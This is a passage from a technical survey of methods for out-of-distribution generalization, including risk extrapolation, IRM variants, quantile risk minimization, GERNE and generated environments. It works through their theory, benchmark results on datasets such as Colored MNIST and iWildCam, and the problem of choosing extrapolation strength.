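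The theorem also applies to the new penalty. If its conditions hold for the loss on each example, then $J_e\le 2L\,R_e$, so $J_e$ is also small once a network has memorized its training data. With two environments and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the extrapolated penalty is at most twice the larger $J_e$. Extrapolation therefore can't make the penalty large again after memorization, though it might slow the memorization. On Colored MNIST, the penalty of plain IRMv1 had fallen almost to zero in the last 50 passes over the data. The two new methods kept higher penalties and performed better on the test data.

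### Simulations with ever more similar environments

Yoshida and Slavakis first test the methods on a linear problem with five causes and five effects of the label. The label is the sum of the causes plus noise of variance 1, and each effect is the label plus noise. In environment $e$, each cause and the noise in each effect have variance $e^2$. The closer the two training values of $e$ are, the more stable the effects appear. The error on the causes is the mean squared difference between their weights and the true value of 1, and the error on the effects is their mean squared weight. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs.

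| Training values of $e$ | Error on | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | causes | 0.49 ± 0.84 | 0.41 ± 0.65 | 0.22 ± 0.37 |
| 0.2 and 2 | effects | 0.21 ± 0.35 | 0.22 ± 0.33 | 0.13 ± 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 1 | causes | 0.80 ± 0.15 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| 0.2 and 1 | effects | 0.46 ± 0.03 | 0.36 ± 0.08 | 0.21 ± 0.06 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | causes | 1.42 ± 0.09 | 1.15 ± 0.02 | 1.01 ± 0.31 |
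| 0.2 and 0.6 | effects | 0.69 ± 0.07 | 0.58 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 |

The differences for the first pair are much smaller than the spread between runs. The second pair is the best evidence for extrapolation, because mm-IRMv1 reduces the error on the causes by 72%, far more than the spread. None of the methods solves the third problem. A model that gave every input a weight of zero would have an error of 1 on the causes and 0 on the effects, which is at least as good as any result in the last two rows.

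The objective doesn't fully explain these gains. With training values of 0.2 and 2, the causal predictor has $J_e$ values of 0.8 and 80, although its IRMv1 penalty is zero in both environments. Even at the weakest settings in the search ($\gamma=1$ and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$), the mm-IRMv1 objective is about 161 for the causal predictor but about 22 for a model that always predicts zero, so minimizing it exactly would not give the causal predictor. The lower errors must therefore come from how training proceeds or from details of the code.

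### Images and the choice between the two forms

The image tests use a large network, ResNet-18, on four datasets. The first two are Colored MNIST and a version of it with pictures of clothing. The third, PACS, contains seven kinds of object in four visual styles, with art paintings as the test environment. The fourth, VLCS, combines photographs from four collections. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

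| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 30.9 | 64.7 | 68.1 | 66.8 |
| Coloured clothing | 28.4 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 73.5 |
| PACS | 76.7 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 72.7 |
| VLCS | 57.7 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| Average | 48.4 | 68.2 | 69.3 | 68.0 |

ERM's low average comes entirely from the two artificially coloured datasets. It is still ahead of all three other methods on PACS.

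v-IRMv1 outperforms IRMv1 by 1.1 points on average, and most of that gain comes from Colored MNIST. On the other three datasets the average gain is only 0.3 points, while the standard deviation of v-IRMv1 over three runs is 3.8 points on PACS and 2.1 on VLCS. The 3.4-point gain on Colored MNIST is well outside the spread of about half a point. But Yoshida and Slavakis used data from the test environment to choose the settings for the coloured datasets, and they tried ten values of an extra setting that v-IRMv1 has. Some of the gain may therefore come from tuning.

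Adding the variance form to two other IRM variants raised their averages by 0.7 and 1.5 points. Extrapolation also slightly reduced the average gap between the networks' confidence and their accuracy, from 16.4 points for IRMv1 to 16.1 for v-IRMv1 and 15.2 for mm-IRMv1.

mm-IRMv1 was the better form in the simulations, and v-IRMv1 was better on most of the images. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute this to the maximum in mm-IRMv1, which makes the gradient change abruptly, as in MM-REx. They expect this to cause more trouble in a network with millions of parameters than in a linear model with ten. They compared two networks on Colored MNIST to check this:

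| Network | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, 0.3 million parameters | 65.7 ± 1.6 | 65.9 ± 1.6 | 67.0 ± 1.0 |
| ResNet-18, 11.7 million parameters | 64.7 ± 0.5 | 68.1 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 0.6 |

The ranking of mm-IRMv1 and v-IRMv1 reverses between the two networks because v-IRMv1 gains 2.2 points in the larger one, while mm-IRMv1 is about equally accurate in both. Instability in the minimax form wouldn't explain that gain. The lead of mm-IRMv1 in the small network is also within the spread.

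### Environment losses as random draws

A developer who uses MM-REx or mm-IRMv1 must choose $\lambda_{\min}$ without knowing how likely the extrapolated conditions are. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, replace this choice with a probability. They assume that the training environments and all future ones are independent draws from the same distribution over environments. For a given model, the environment losses are then draws from a distribution of single numbers, which is much easier to describe than a distribution of hospitals or cameras.

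*Quantile risk minimization* looks for the model with the lowest $\alpha$-quantile of this distribution:

$$\min_f\;\min\big\{t:\;\Pr_e\big(R_e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha\big\}.$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, the loss stays at or below $t$ in at least nine environments out of ten. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ minimizes the median loss, and setting $\alpha=1$ minimizes the worst-case loss.

The method extrapolates when it estimates the distribution from $m$ training losses. The quantiles of the raw sample cannot exceed its largest loss. Eastwood and colleagues therefore use kernel density estimation, which replaces each loss with a normal curve centred on it and averages the curves. The estimated distribution then has a tail beyond the largest observed loss. The width of each curve is proportional to the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the training losses, so the tail is longer when the losses differ more. For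 ten environments, the default width is about $0.67\,\hat\sigma$.

A simpler version fits a single normal curve to the losses. Its $\alpha$-quantile is

$$\bar R+z_\alpha\,\hat\sigma,$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard normal distribution. This is the objective of Risk Variance Penalization, but its strength now has an interpretation as a probability. For two environments it is also the MM-REx objective with $\lambda_{\min}=\frac12-z_\alpha/\sqrt2$, so we can translate the thresholds found earlier for Colored MNIST:

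| $\alpha$ | $z_\alpha$ | $\lambda_{\min}$ | Equivalent or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Average loss |
| 0.76 | 0.71 | 0 | Group DRO |
| 0.92 | 1.41 | −0.5 | Colour and shape rules tie on 0-1 error |
| 0.9999996 | 4.95 | −3 | Best cross-entropy predictor ignores colour |

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $z_\alpha$ grows without limit, and so does the penalty on any difference between the losses. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the model with the lowest loss among those whose losses are equal across the training environments, as it does under strong extrapolation with MM-REx. They show the same for kernel density estimates whose width shrinks to zero only if $\hat\sigma$ does.

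The smoothing is essential for extrapolation. An alternative objective is the average loss over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of environments. Eastwood and colleagues show that this average equals the largest expected loss under any reweighting that multiplies no environment's probability by more than $1/(1-\alpha)$. The weights are never negative, so without smoothing this objective only interpolates.

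### How literally to take the probability

With two environments, the probability depends mostly on the assumed shape of the tail. The colour rule has training errors of 0.10 and 0.20, with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Its test error of 0.90 is more than ten standard deviations above the mean, so a normal curve fitted to the training errors assigns a probability of about $10^{-26}$ to an error that high.

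Colored MNIST therefore contradicts the assumption that the test environment comes from the same distribution as the training environments. Quantile risk minimization works there only because an extreme $\alpha$ makes the losses equal. Eastwood and colleagues searched values of $\alpha$ from $1-e^{-100}$ to $1-e^{-1000}$. Even the smallest, taken literally, would allow failure in only about one in $10^{43}$ environments.

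The interpretation is more reasonable with many environments. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of environments and the number of examples in each grow. They suggest training on data from 100 randomly selected American hospitals, then using the model in all American hospitals. They admit that environments are rarely independent in practice, since hospitals, for example, share funders and suppliers.

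Eastwood and colleagues' theory also strengthens the causal case for equal losses. In linear models, Krueger and colleagues' first theorem requires three interventions on every input because its proof uses only the equality of the losses. Eastwood and colleagues also require the equal losses to be as low as possible. In the earlier example with one cause and one effect, the causal predictor was not the only one with equal losses when the effect was set to −2 and 2. But it has the lowest loss of those predictors, so these two environments are enough to identify it.

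In general, one intervention per input is then enough, under the same conditions as in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Inputs that aren't effects of the label need no intervention if the data contain enough independent variation in them. The result still requires the causal predictor to have the same loss in every environment, so it doesn't apply when the label is noisier in some environments.

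### Results for quantile risk minimization

On Colored MNIST, quantile risk minimization did about as well as V-REx. After 400 steps of ERM training, it reached 71.4% test accuracy, compared with 71.6% for V-REx, 69.7% for IRM and 72.1% for a network trained on greyscale images. Without those ERM steps, quantile risk minimization reached only 53.4%, V-REx 55.2% and IRM 52.5%. Using quantiles instead of a variance penalty therefore doesn't remove the need to learn features first. The researchers again used test data to choose the settings.

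iWildCam is a better test of the probabilistic idea. It contains wildlife photographs of 182 species from 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. The table shows how the loss was distributed over the test cameras.

| Training objective | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
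| Quantile, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

The highest loss falls by about a third at $\alpha=0.99$, and the model trained for the 90% quantile has the lowest loss at that quantile. But its median loss is also lower than that of the model trained for the median, so $\alpha$ only roughly matches the quantile at which a model does best. The mean loss also falls, which is surprising for a method that targets the tail. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras are harder than the training cameras. The quantile models also started from a fully trained ERM network, so additional training may account for part of the improvement.

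In the other large test, models predict properties of molecules. It has 44,930 training and 43,793 test environments, with an average of 3.6 molecules in each. Setting $\alpha=0.99$ raised the mean loss from ERM's 0.051 to 0.053 but lowered the highest loss from 16.04 to 7.16. The highest loss comes from a single environment and may depend on a few molecules. The 99% quantile is more reliable, and it fell from 0.49 to 0.46. The published quantiles for IRM and group DRO on this dataset are identical to those on iWildCam, evidently because of a copying error, so only the comparison with ERM is usable.

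Eastwood and colleagues also tested their method on five image datasets, but each had only four or six environments, too few to examine quantiles. Average accuracy was 64.1% for their method, 63.3% for ERM and 61.9% for V-REx.

### Two batches from one dataset

Quantile risk minimization and the extrapolated penalties require data from several environments. GERNE, the method in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2025), instead creates two environments from a single dataset. Its basic form requires a label for the spurious feature of every training example. It groups the examples by class and spurious feature, as Sagawa and colleagues did with birds and backgrounds.

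At every step, GERNE draws two batches with the same number of examples from each class. In the *biased* batch, the spurious feature is distributed within each class as it is in the dataset. In the *less biased* batch, its distribution is closer to uniform. If the feature has $A$ possible values and one of them makes up a share $p$ of a class, its share in the less biased batch is

$$(1-c)\,p+\frac{c}{A},\qquad 0<c\le1.$$

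With $\mathcal{L}_b$ and $\mathcal{L}_{lb}$ for the losses on the biased and less biased batches and $\kappa$ for the extrapolation factor (which Asaad and colleagues call $\beta$), GERNE updates the model with the gradient

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{lb}+\kappa\,(\nabla\mathcal{L}_{lb}-\nabla\mathcal{L}_b)=(1+\kappa)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{lb}-\kappa\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_b.$$

For positive $\kappa$, this is the gradient of an extrapolated loss with weights $1+\kappa$ and $-\kappa$. DIRM penalizes differences between the environments' gradients, whereas GERNE moves along such a difference toward less bias.

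Suppose that 95% of the images in each of two classes have the usual background. With $c=1/2$, the less biased batch has 72.5%. Training then proceeds, on average, as if the usual background had these shares:

| $\kappa$ | Share with the usual background | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 95% | ERM with balanced classes |
| 0 | 72.5% | Training on the less biased batch |
| 1 | 50% | Resampling the groups to equal size |
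| 2 | 27.5% | Usual background rarer than the unusual one |
| 3.22 | 0% | Upper limit |

The limit ensures that no group has a negative share. GERNE can enforce this because the groups are known, whereas a developer using MM-REx usually can't tell which extrapolated distributions are possible. On a dataset of digits in ten colours, the limit was $\kappa=1.22$. Training was noisier at 1.2 and diverged beyond the limit. If a group's share is negative, the extrapolated cross-entropy can decrease without bound. MM-REx prevents this by taking a maximum, but GERNE's weights are fixed.

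Below the limit, GERNE extrapolates from the two batches but only interpolates between the groups. Group DRO over the same groups already covers every distribution that GERNE can imitate. A developer could also sample the groups in the desired proportions and get the same gradient on average, though the random variation around that average would differ. Asaad and colleagues argue that GERNE's extra noise can help the network escape *sharp minima*, solutions where a small change in the parameters greatly increases the loss, and so generalize better.

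### Results for gradient extrapolation

The table compares GERNE with group DRO and with resampling the groups to equal size, when the spurious feature is recorded. It gives, in percent, average accuracy over equally weighted groups for the digits and CIFAR-10, minority-group accuracy for faces, and worst-group accuracy for the last three datasets.

| Dataset | Group DRO | Resampling | GERNE |
|---|---|---|---|
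| Coloured digits, 0.5% minority | 63.1 | 77.7 | 77.8 |
| Coloured digits, 5% minority | 84.2 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10 with added textures, 1% minority | 38.3 | 50.1 | 50.8 |
| Faces, 0.5% minority | – | 69.8 | 77.1 |
| Water birds and land birds | 78.6 | 77.7 | 90.2 |
| Celebrity faces | 89.0 | 87.4 | 92.0 |
| Online comments | 70.6 | 73.3 | 74.7 |

The first four rows isolate the effect of extrapolation best, because the resampling results there come from GERNE with $c=1$ and $\kappa=0$. Extrapolation adds less than one point on the digits and CIFAR-10. The 7.3-point gain on faces is large, but it is measured only on the minority group, and giving that group more weight should improve its score whether or not the model improves overall. In the last three rows, the results for the other methods come from an earlier benchmark with the same settings. GERNE's leads there are substantial,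 though on the bird images another method that retrains only the last layer reached 91.0%.

When nobody has recorded the spurious feature, Asaad and colleagues first train a deliberately biased network. In each class, they treat the images on which it is least confident as the minority. This guess can be poor. In one experiment on the digits, true minority images made up less than 40% of the guessed minority when it contained 1% of the images. Ordinary resampling from the guessed minority cannot raise the true minority's share above its share of that group.

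They prove that extrapolation can go further, but only by giving the low-confidence group a share above 100% and the other group a negative share. This violates their own limits on $\kappa$, so a developer who respects those limits can achieve only what resampling can.

GERNE still reached 89.9% on the birds with no labels for the spurious feature, even for choosing the settings. It fell to 74.2% on celebrity faces and to 63.1% on online comments, where ERM reached 63.2%.

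### What each method assumes about new environments

Suppose hospitals tend to use portable scanners for their sickest patients, so a diagnostic network learns to recognize the scanner instead of the disease. A new hospital might use portable scanners for every patient. GERNE is suited to this change if the training data record the scanner type and include some healthy patients scanned with a portable device. It assumes that the new hospital has the same groups of patients as the training data, in different proportions. Reweighting those groups cannot represent a scanner that no training hospital used.

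The extrapolated penalties don't require a record of the scanner type. They rely on the same premise as MM-REx, that the new hospital differs from the training hospitals in the same ways they differ from each other, but by more. Even if that premise holds exactly, a low extrapolated penalty bounds only the gradient at the new hospital, so the loss there could still be high.

Quantile risk minimization assumes that training and future hospitals come from the same distribution, but not that only certain things differ between them. It can handle an unfamiliar scanner if unfamiliar equipment is about as common among the training hospitals as among future ones, and if the estimated tail is accurate. The assumption fails when the new hospital comes from a different population, such as another country, or when a new guideline changes how all hospitals use their scanners. Neither change can be detected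 from the training losses.

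## How many environments extrapolation needs

Each training environment supplies one loss, so $m$ environments supply only $m-1$ differences for extrapolation to act on, while a network may be able to use thousands of spurious features. The linear theorem in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* assumes three interventions on every input, which is sufficient but not always necessary. Under other assumptions, the number of environments needed for $d$ spurious features ranges from roughly $\log d$ to $d+1$.

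### Spurious features that two environments leave undetected

Suppose we add a second spurious feature to Colored MNIST, a small mark in the top left corner for label 0 and in the top right corner for label 1. In both training environments, 15% of the marks are in the wrong corner. Colour still contradicts the label in 20% of the images in one environment and 10% in the other, and shape contradicts it in 25% in both. The three kinds of error are independent.

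| Rule | Error, first environment | Error, second environment | V-REx objective | MM-REx objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.20 | 0.10 | $0.30+0.0025\,\beta$ | $0.20-0.10\,\lambda_{\min}$ |
| Mark | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The mark rule has a lower objective than the shape rule at every penalty strength and every $\lambda_{\min}$. Extrapolation therefore makes the model switch from using colour to using the mark instead of shape. If 90% of the marks are in the wrong corner at test time, the model is wrong on 90% of the images.

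Extrapolation can also miss a spurious feature whose error rate varies between training environments. Suppose the mark is wrong on 10% of images in the first environment and 20% in the second, while colour is wrong on 20% and 10%. A majority vote of shape, colour and mark is wrong when colour and mark are both wrong (probability 0.02), or when they disagree and shape is wrong ($0.26\times0.25=0.065$). Its error is 0.085 in both environments, so it again has a lower V-REx and MM-REx objective than the shape rule at any strength. If colour and mark are each wrong on 90% of the test images, the vote's error is 0.855.

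A third environment can break this tie. If colour and mark are each wrong on 10% of the images there, the vote's error is 0.055, so it no longer has equal error in every environment. The shape rule is then the most accurate of all rules with equal error in the three environments.

### One more environment than spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general version of this count. In their model the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the input is a linear mixture of stable features $z_c$ and $d_s$ spurious features $z_s$:

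$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_c,\sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_s\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_e,\sigma_e^2I).$$

Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ depend on the environment. If there are more than $d_s$ environments, then, barring coincidences, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only the stable features. If there are $d_s$ or fewer and their means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses spurious features also satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss than the best stable predictor.

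Their construction looks for a direction $p$ of length 1 in the space of spurious features such that, for some constant $c$,

$$p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,c\quad\text{in every training environment.}$$

This gives one equation per environment in the $d_s$ components of $p$, so a solution exists when $m\le d_s$. The best weight on the combined feature $p^\top z_s$ is then $2c$ in every environment, so the feature satisfies IRM's invariance condition.

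The result extends to V-REx. If we require $p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e c$ instead, a classifier that uses only $p^\top z_s$ has the same 0-1 error in every environment. With balanced labels, this error is lower than that of any classifier that uses only the stable features whenever $c>\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$. The spurious classifier then has a lower V-REx objective at any $\beta$ and a lower MM-REx objective at any $\lambda_{\min}$. For cross-entropy, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that V-REx fails similarly when the noise variance is the same in every environment.

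In simulations with unit variances, the purely spurious classifier scored best until the number of environments reached about the number of spurious features minus the number of stable ones. With 100 spurious and 10 stable features, that is about 90 environments. For a dataset from five hospitals, the linear theory therefore gives little reason to trust equal losses unless only a few features are spurious.

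These counts also assume unlimited data from each environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that IRM can miss natural invariances even when given the exact distributions, and that it is extremely sensitive to sampling error.

### Using more than one number per environment

The linear count is a limit on what losses or optimal classifiers can reveal, and an environment's data contain much more. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, compare the covariances of the features given the label, which provide a whole matrix of numbers per environment. Their algorithm works in rounds:

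1. Take a small group of environments that no earlier round has used.
2. Find the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances, given the label, match across that group, and discard the rest.
3. Repeat until only as many dimensions remain as there are stable features, then train a classifier on them.

Stable features survive every round because their distribution given the label never changes. With high probability, each round at least halves the number of spurious dimensions, so removing 1,000 of them takes about ten rounds. The number of environments needed grows with $\log d_s$, apart from further logarithmic factors in the size of each group. Each round uses fresh environments because a spurious combination that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next.

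The guarantee assumes that every spurious direction varies between environments. Chen and colleagues model this variation by adding an independent random matrix to the spurious features' covariance in each environment. The mark with a constant 15% error would violate this assumption, so the matching would not remove it. Stable features must not vary at all, so the algorithm could discard a useful symptom just because it is more severe among one hospital's patients. The algorithm must also be given the number of stable features, and the theory covers only linear mixtures and unlimited data.

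Under the same assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that IRM can still accept purely spurious features despite the extra variation when there are at most $d_s$ environments. ERM can do worse than chance when the spurious correlations reverse. They don't analyse V-REx, but counting equations and weights suggests the same limit. Requiring equal losses in $m$ environments imposes $m-1$ equations, and a linear rule on the spurious features has $d_s$ weights that can be adjusted to satisfy them.

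Chen and colleagues ran experiments with 3 to 15 environments, each with 1,000 examples that had 3 stable and 32 spurious features. The iterative method had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments. CORAL, an older method that matches covariances while it trains the classifier, also needed far fewer environments than ERM and IRM. On handwritten digits with an added row of label-dependent noise, the iterative method's separate matching stage would not have found features informative about the label. Chen and colleagues therefore tested versions of CORAL, and matching at several layers worked better than matching at the last layer. These experiments support using covariances when the stable features keep the same distribution across environments, but they didn't test risk extrapolation.

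### Nonlinear models and distant environments

No fixed number of environments is enough for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features when their values lie near the mean for either label in at least one training environment, and uses them as ERM would everywhere else. With 1,000 spurious features of unit variance, if "near" means within a distance of 39, at most about 3 in $10^{14}$ training examples fall outside the region where the predictor ignores them.

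On the training data, this predictor is almost indistinguishable from one that uses only stable features. If a share $p$ of the examples fall outside, the variance of its 0-1 losses is at most $p^2/4$, so the V-REx penalty can't exclude it. In a test environment whose mean is far from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside and the predictor behaves like the ERM predictor. If the correlations also reverse and the spurious features are strong enough, it is wrong on about 97% of the examples. To prevent this, the training environments would have to roughly cover the possible ones, and then ERM or group DRO would probably do just as well.

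The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training a network would find it. The construction works because there is no training data far from the training means, which is a problem for any method that relies only on losses in the training environments. V-REx's success on Colored MNIST doesn't contradict the theorem, because the test environment contains the same kinds of coloured digits as the training environments, in different proportions. V-REx's results on the simulated control tasks are better evidence that networks can perform well outside the training range.

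### Environments that arrive one at a time

A developer who can retrain doesn't need every environment at the start. Rosenfeld and colleagues model this situation as a repeated game. The best guaranteed regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\log T$ for mixtures and like $\sqrt T$ for extrapolations that the adversary fixes in advance. ERM or a noisy variant achieves these rates.

For mixtures, an additional round after $t$ environments adds regret of order $1/t$. The bound depends on how strongly the adversary can always pull the model away from its current parameters, not directly on the number of environments in the set, so a set of ten nearly identical hospitals is no harder than a set of two.

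With all constants set to one, reaching an average regret of 0.01 takes about 650 rounds for mixtures and 10,000 for extrapolations. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that extrapolation doesn't need significantly more data than interpolation, which understates this difference.

The computational gap is larger. Their proof encodes a graph with $n$ nodes in two convex losses. Let $\alpha=|\lambda_{\min}|$, let $A$ be the matrix that records which nodes are connected, and let the model's parameters $\theta$ be non-negative numbers that sum to one:

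$$R_1=\frac{\theta^\top(nI+A)\theta}{1+\alpha},\qquad R_2=\frac{(n-1)\|\theta\|^2}{\alpha},\qquad(1+\alpha)R_1-\alpha R_2=\theta^\top(I+A)\theta.$$

The minimum of the last expression is one divided by the size of the largest set of nodes in which no two are connected. Even approximating that size is NP-hard, and a learner whose average regret vanished quickly would solve this problem.

The construction also applies to MM-REx without repetition. If $\alpha\ge n-1$, $R_1$ is never below $R_2$, and the last expression is the MM-REx objective. So two convex environment losses can be enough to make MM-REx intractable. This is a worst case, though, and extrapolation stays convex in the linear models with one undisturbed environment.

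The optimality of ERM concerns how fast regret grows against the worst sequence, so it doesn't imply that ERM does well in any particular environment. Suppose that, after the two original Colored MNIST environments, every new one has the reversed colours. A developer retrains with ERM after each environment and weights all past environments equally:

| New environment | Rule chosen by ERM | Error of ERM | Error of shape rule |
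|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Colour | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 2nd to 9th | Shape | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10th onwards | Colour, reversed | 0.10 | 0.25 |

From the fourteenth new environment on, ERM has the lower total error. But extrapolation would have prevented ERM's failure in the first new environment, and Rosenfeld and colleagues present the game only as a supplement to worst-case analysis of a single round.

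### Generating environments

Many datasets don't record which environment each example came from. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, create environments by transforming the available data. The developer supplies a family of transformations with a parameter $t$, such as a rotation angle or the probability that colour contradicts the label. The method learns a distribution $\Pi$ over $t$ together with the model. At each training step it draws a few values of $t$ and computes a loss $R_t$ for each. The version for V-REx minimizes

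$$\mathbb E_{t\sim\Pi}[R_t(f)]+\eta\,\mathrm{Var}_{t\sim\Pi}[R_t(f)]+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,\Pi_0).$$

The last term penalizes the distance of $\Pi$ from a fixed starting distribution $\Pi_0$. Replacing the variance with other penalties gives adaptive versions of IRM and CORAL, and group DRO has a version with a smoothed maximum.

The formula minimizes over $\Pi$ as well as over the model. Without the last term, $\Pi$ could settle on the single easiest transformation, where the variance is zero. But Matymov and colleagues describe $\Pi$ as maximizing the variance late in training, which the printed objective doesn't reward. An experiment with the IRM version on Colored MNIST fits the formula better than this description. Removing the last term lowered the average colour error rate of the generated environments from 0.35 to 0.20, and worst-case accuracy from 72.3% to 67.5%.

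They tested the V-REx version on Sagawa and colleagues' bird images:

| Training, smaller network | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.2 | 60.0 |
| V-REx, fixed environments | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| Generated environments, no variance penalty | 87.2 | 74.5 |
| Generated environments with variance penalty | 88.8 | 78.0 |

Adding either the penalty or the generated environments to the other raises worst-group accuracy by about 4 points. Matymov and colleagues do not report how much these results vary between runs. They chose when to stop training based on worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels for that data. With a larger network, adaptive V-REx reached 80.5% worst-group accuracy, below the 86.0% of group DRO with known groups.

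The only reported Colored MNIST result is for the IRM version, which reached 72.3% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 66.8% for IRM on the usual training environments. IRM did about as well (72.2%) on hand-picked environments with colour error rates of 0.2 and 0.8. On rotated digits, accuracy at the worst angle rose from 65.8% to 94.2%, but the method could generate all five test angles, while the comparison model trained on only two. These gains mostly reflect the value of knowing which transformation matters and being able to produce it.

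Generated environments can cover conditions that no extrapolation reaches, such as digits rotated by 45 degrees when every training digit is upright or rotated by 90 degrees. Which conditions they cover depends on the developer's list of transformations rather than the number of training environments.

The accompanying guarantee is weak. For losses between 0 and 1, it bounds the test loss by the average training loss plus $\sqrt{\rho/2}$, where $\rho$ is the KL divergence of the test distribution over transformations from $\Pi$. If $\Pi$ gives five angles equal probability and the test uses only one of them, the added term is 0.90.

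In the first example with the corner mark, one transformation would be enough. Placing the mark at random creates an environment where the mark rule has an error of 0.50 instead of 0.15, a difference V-REx can detect. But the developer has to suspect the mark before choosing that transformation. Extrapolation requires training environments in which the spurious feature's reliability differs, though nobody has to name the feature.

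## Benchmark results and the choice of extrapolation strength

Even with enough training environments, a developer still has to decide how strongly to extrapolate. MM-REx needs a value for $\lambda_{\min}$, and V-REx needs a value for $\beta$ and a time to introduce the penalty. Developers usually choose such settings by training several models and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. But without data from the test environment, the held-out data must come from the training environments, where the spurious feature still predicts the label. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule classifies 85% of held-out training images correctly, and the shape rule only 75%. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy on these images therefore rules out every setting that makes the model ignore colour.

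### Three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that choosing the settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. In their view, a method is incomplete if it doesn't include a way to choose its settings. They built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets with common code for training and testing, and compared three selection rules:

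- *Training-environment validation* sets aside a fifth of the data from each training environment, pools these parts, and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. It assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- *Leave-one-environment-out validation* trains a model without one of the training environments and tests it there, then repeats this for each training environment. It keeps the settings with the highest average accuracy and retrains on all the environments. It assumes that training and test environments come from the same distribution over environments.
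- *Test-environment validation* keeps the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this rule an oracle and don't accept it as a valid benchmark. To limit the advantage it gives, they allow one look at the test data for each of 20 random combinations of settings, and they don't let it decide when to stop training.

Leaving out an environment for validation tests each model on an unfamiliar environment, but it can't help choose an extrapolation strength when there are only two training environments. Each validation run then trains on a single environment. The variance of one loss is zero, and a single weight must be 1 because the weights sum to one, so V-REx and MM-REx are the same as ERM at every strength.

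With more environments, the rule works only in some cases. Suppose that Colored MNIST had three training environments with colour error rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.55, and that every training run ended in either the colour rule or the shape rule:

| Colour error rate of the environment left out | ERM learns | Its error there | V-REx with a strong penalty learns | Its error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
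| 0.05 | Shape | 0.25 | Shape | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | Shape | 0.25 | Shape | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | Colour | 0.55 | Shape | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.35 | | 0.25 |

Here the selection rule correctly chooses the strong penalty. Training-environment validation would choose the colour rule, whose average error over the three environments is 0.233. But group DRO finds the shape rule without any extrapolation, because colour has a worst training error of 0.55. In general, ERM's average in the table can exceed 0.25 only if colour is wrong on more than a quarter of the images in some training environment, and group DRO then prefers shape as well. Negative weights are meant for the case where colour is better than shape in every training environment, and in that case leaving out environments gives no reason to use them.

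Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention selecting by the method's own training objective, including the penalty. This can't determine the extrapolation strength either, because it would favour the weakest extrapolation available. For any model, raising $\beta$ increases the V-REx objective or leaves it unchanged, so the lowest achievable value never falls as $\beta$ grows. Making $\lambda_{\min}$ more negative has the same effect, because it widens the set over which MM-REx takes its maximum.

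### V-REx on DomainBed

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports V-REx results with training-environment validation for the four DomainBed datasets that needed the least compute. These are Colored MNIST, PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four visual styles. DomainBed uses each environment of a dataset as the test environment once and averages the results. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

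| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.1 | 52.1 ± 0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 78.1 ± 0.0 | 77.9 ± 0.5 |
| PACS | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 85.8 ± 0.6 |
| OfficeHome | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 66.6 ± 1.0 | 66.7 ± 0.5 |
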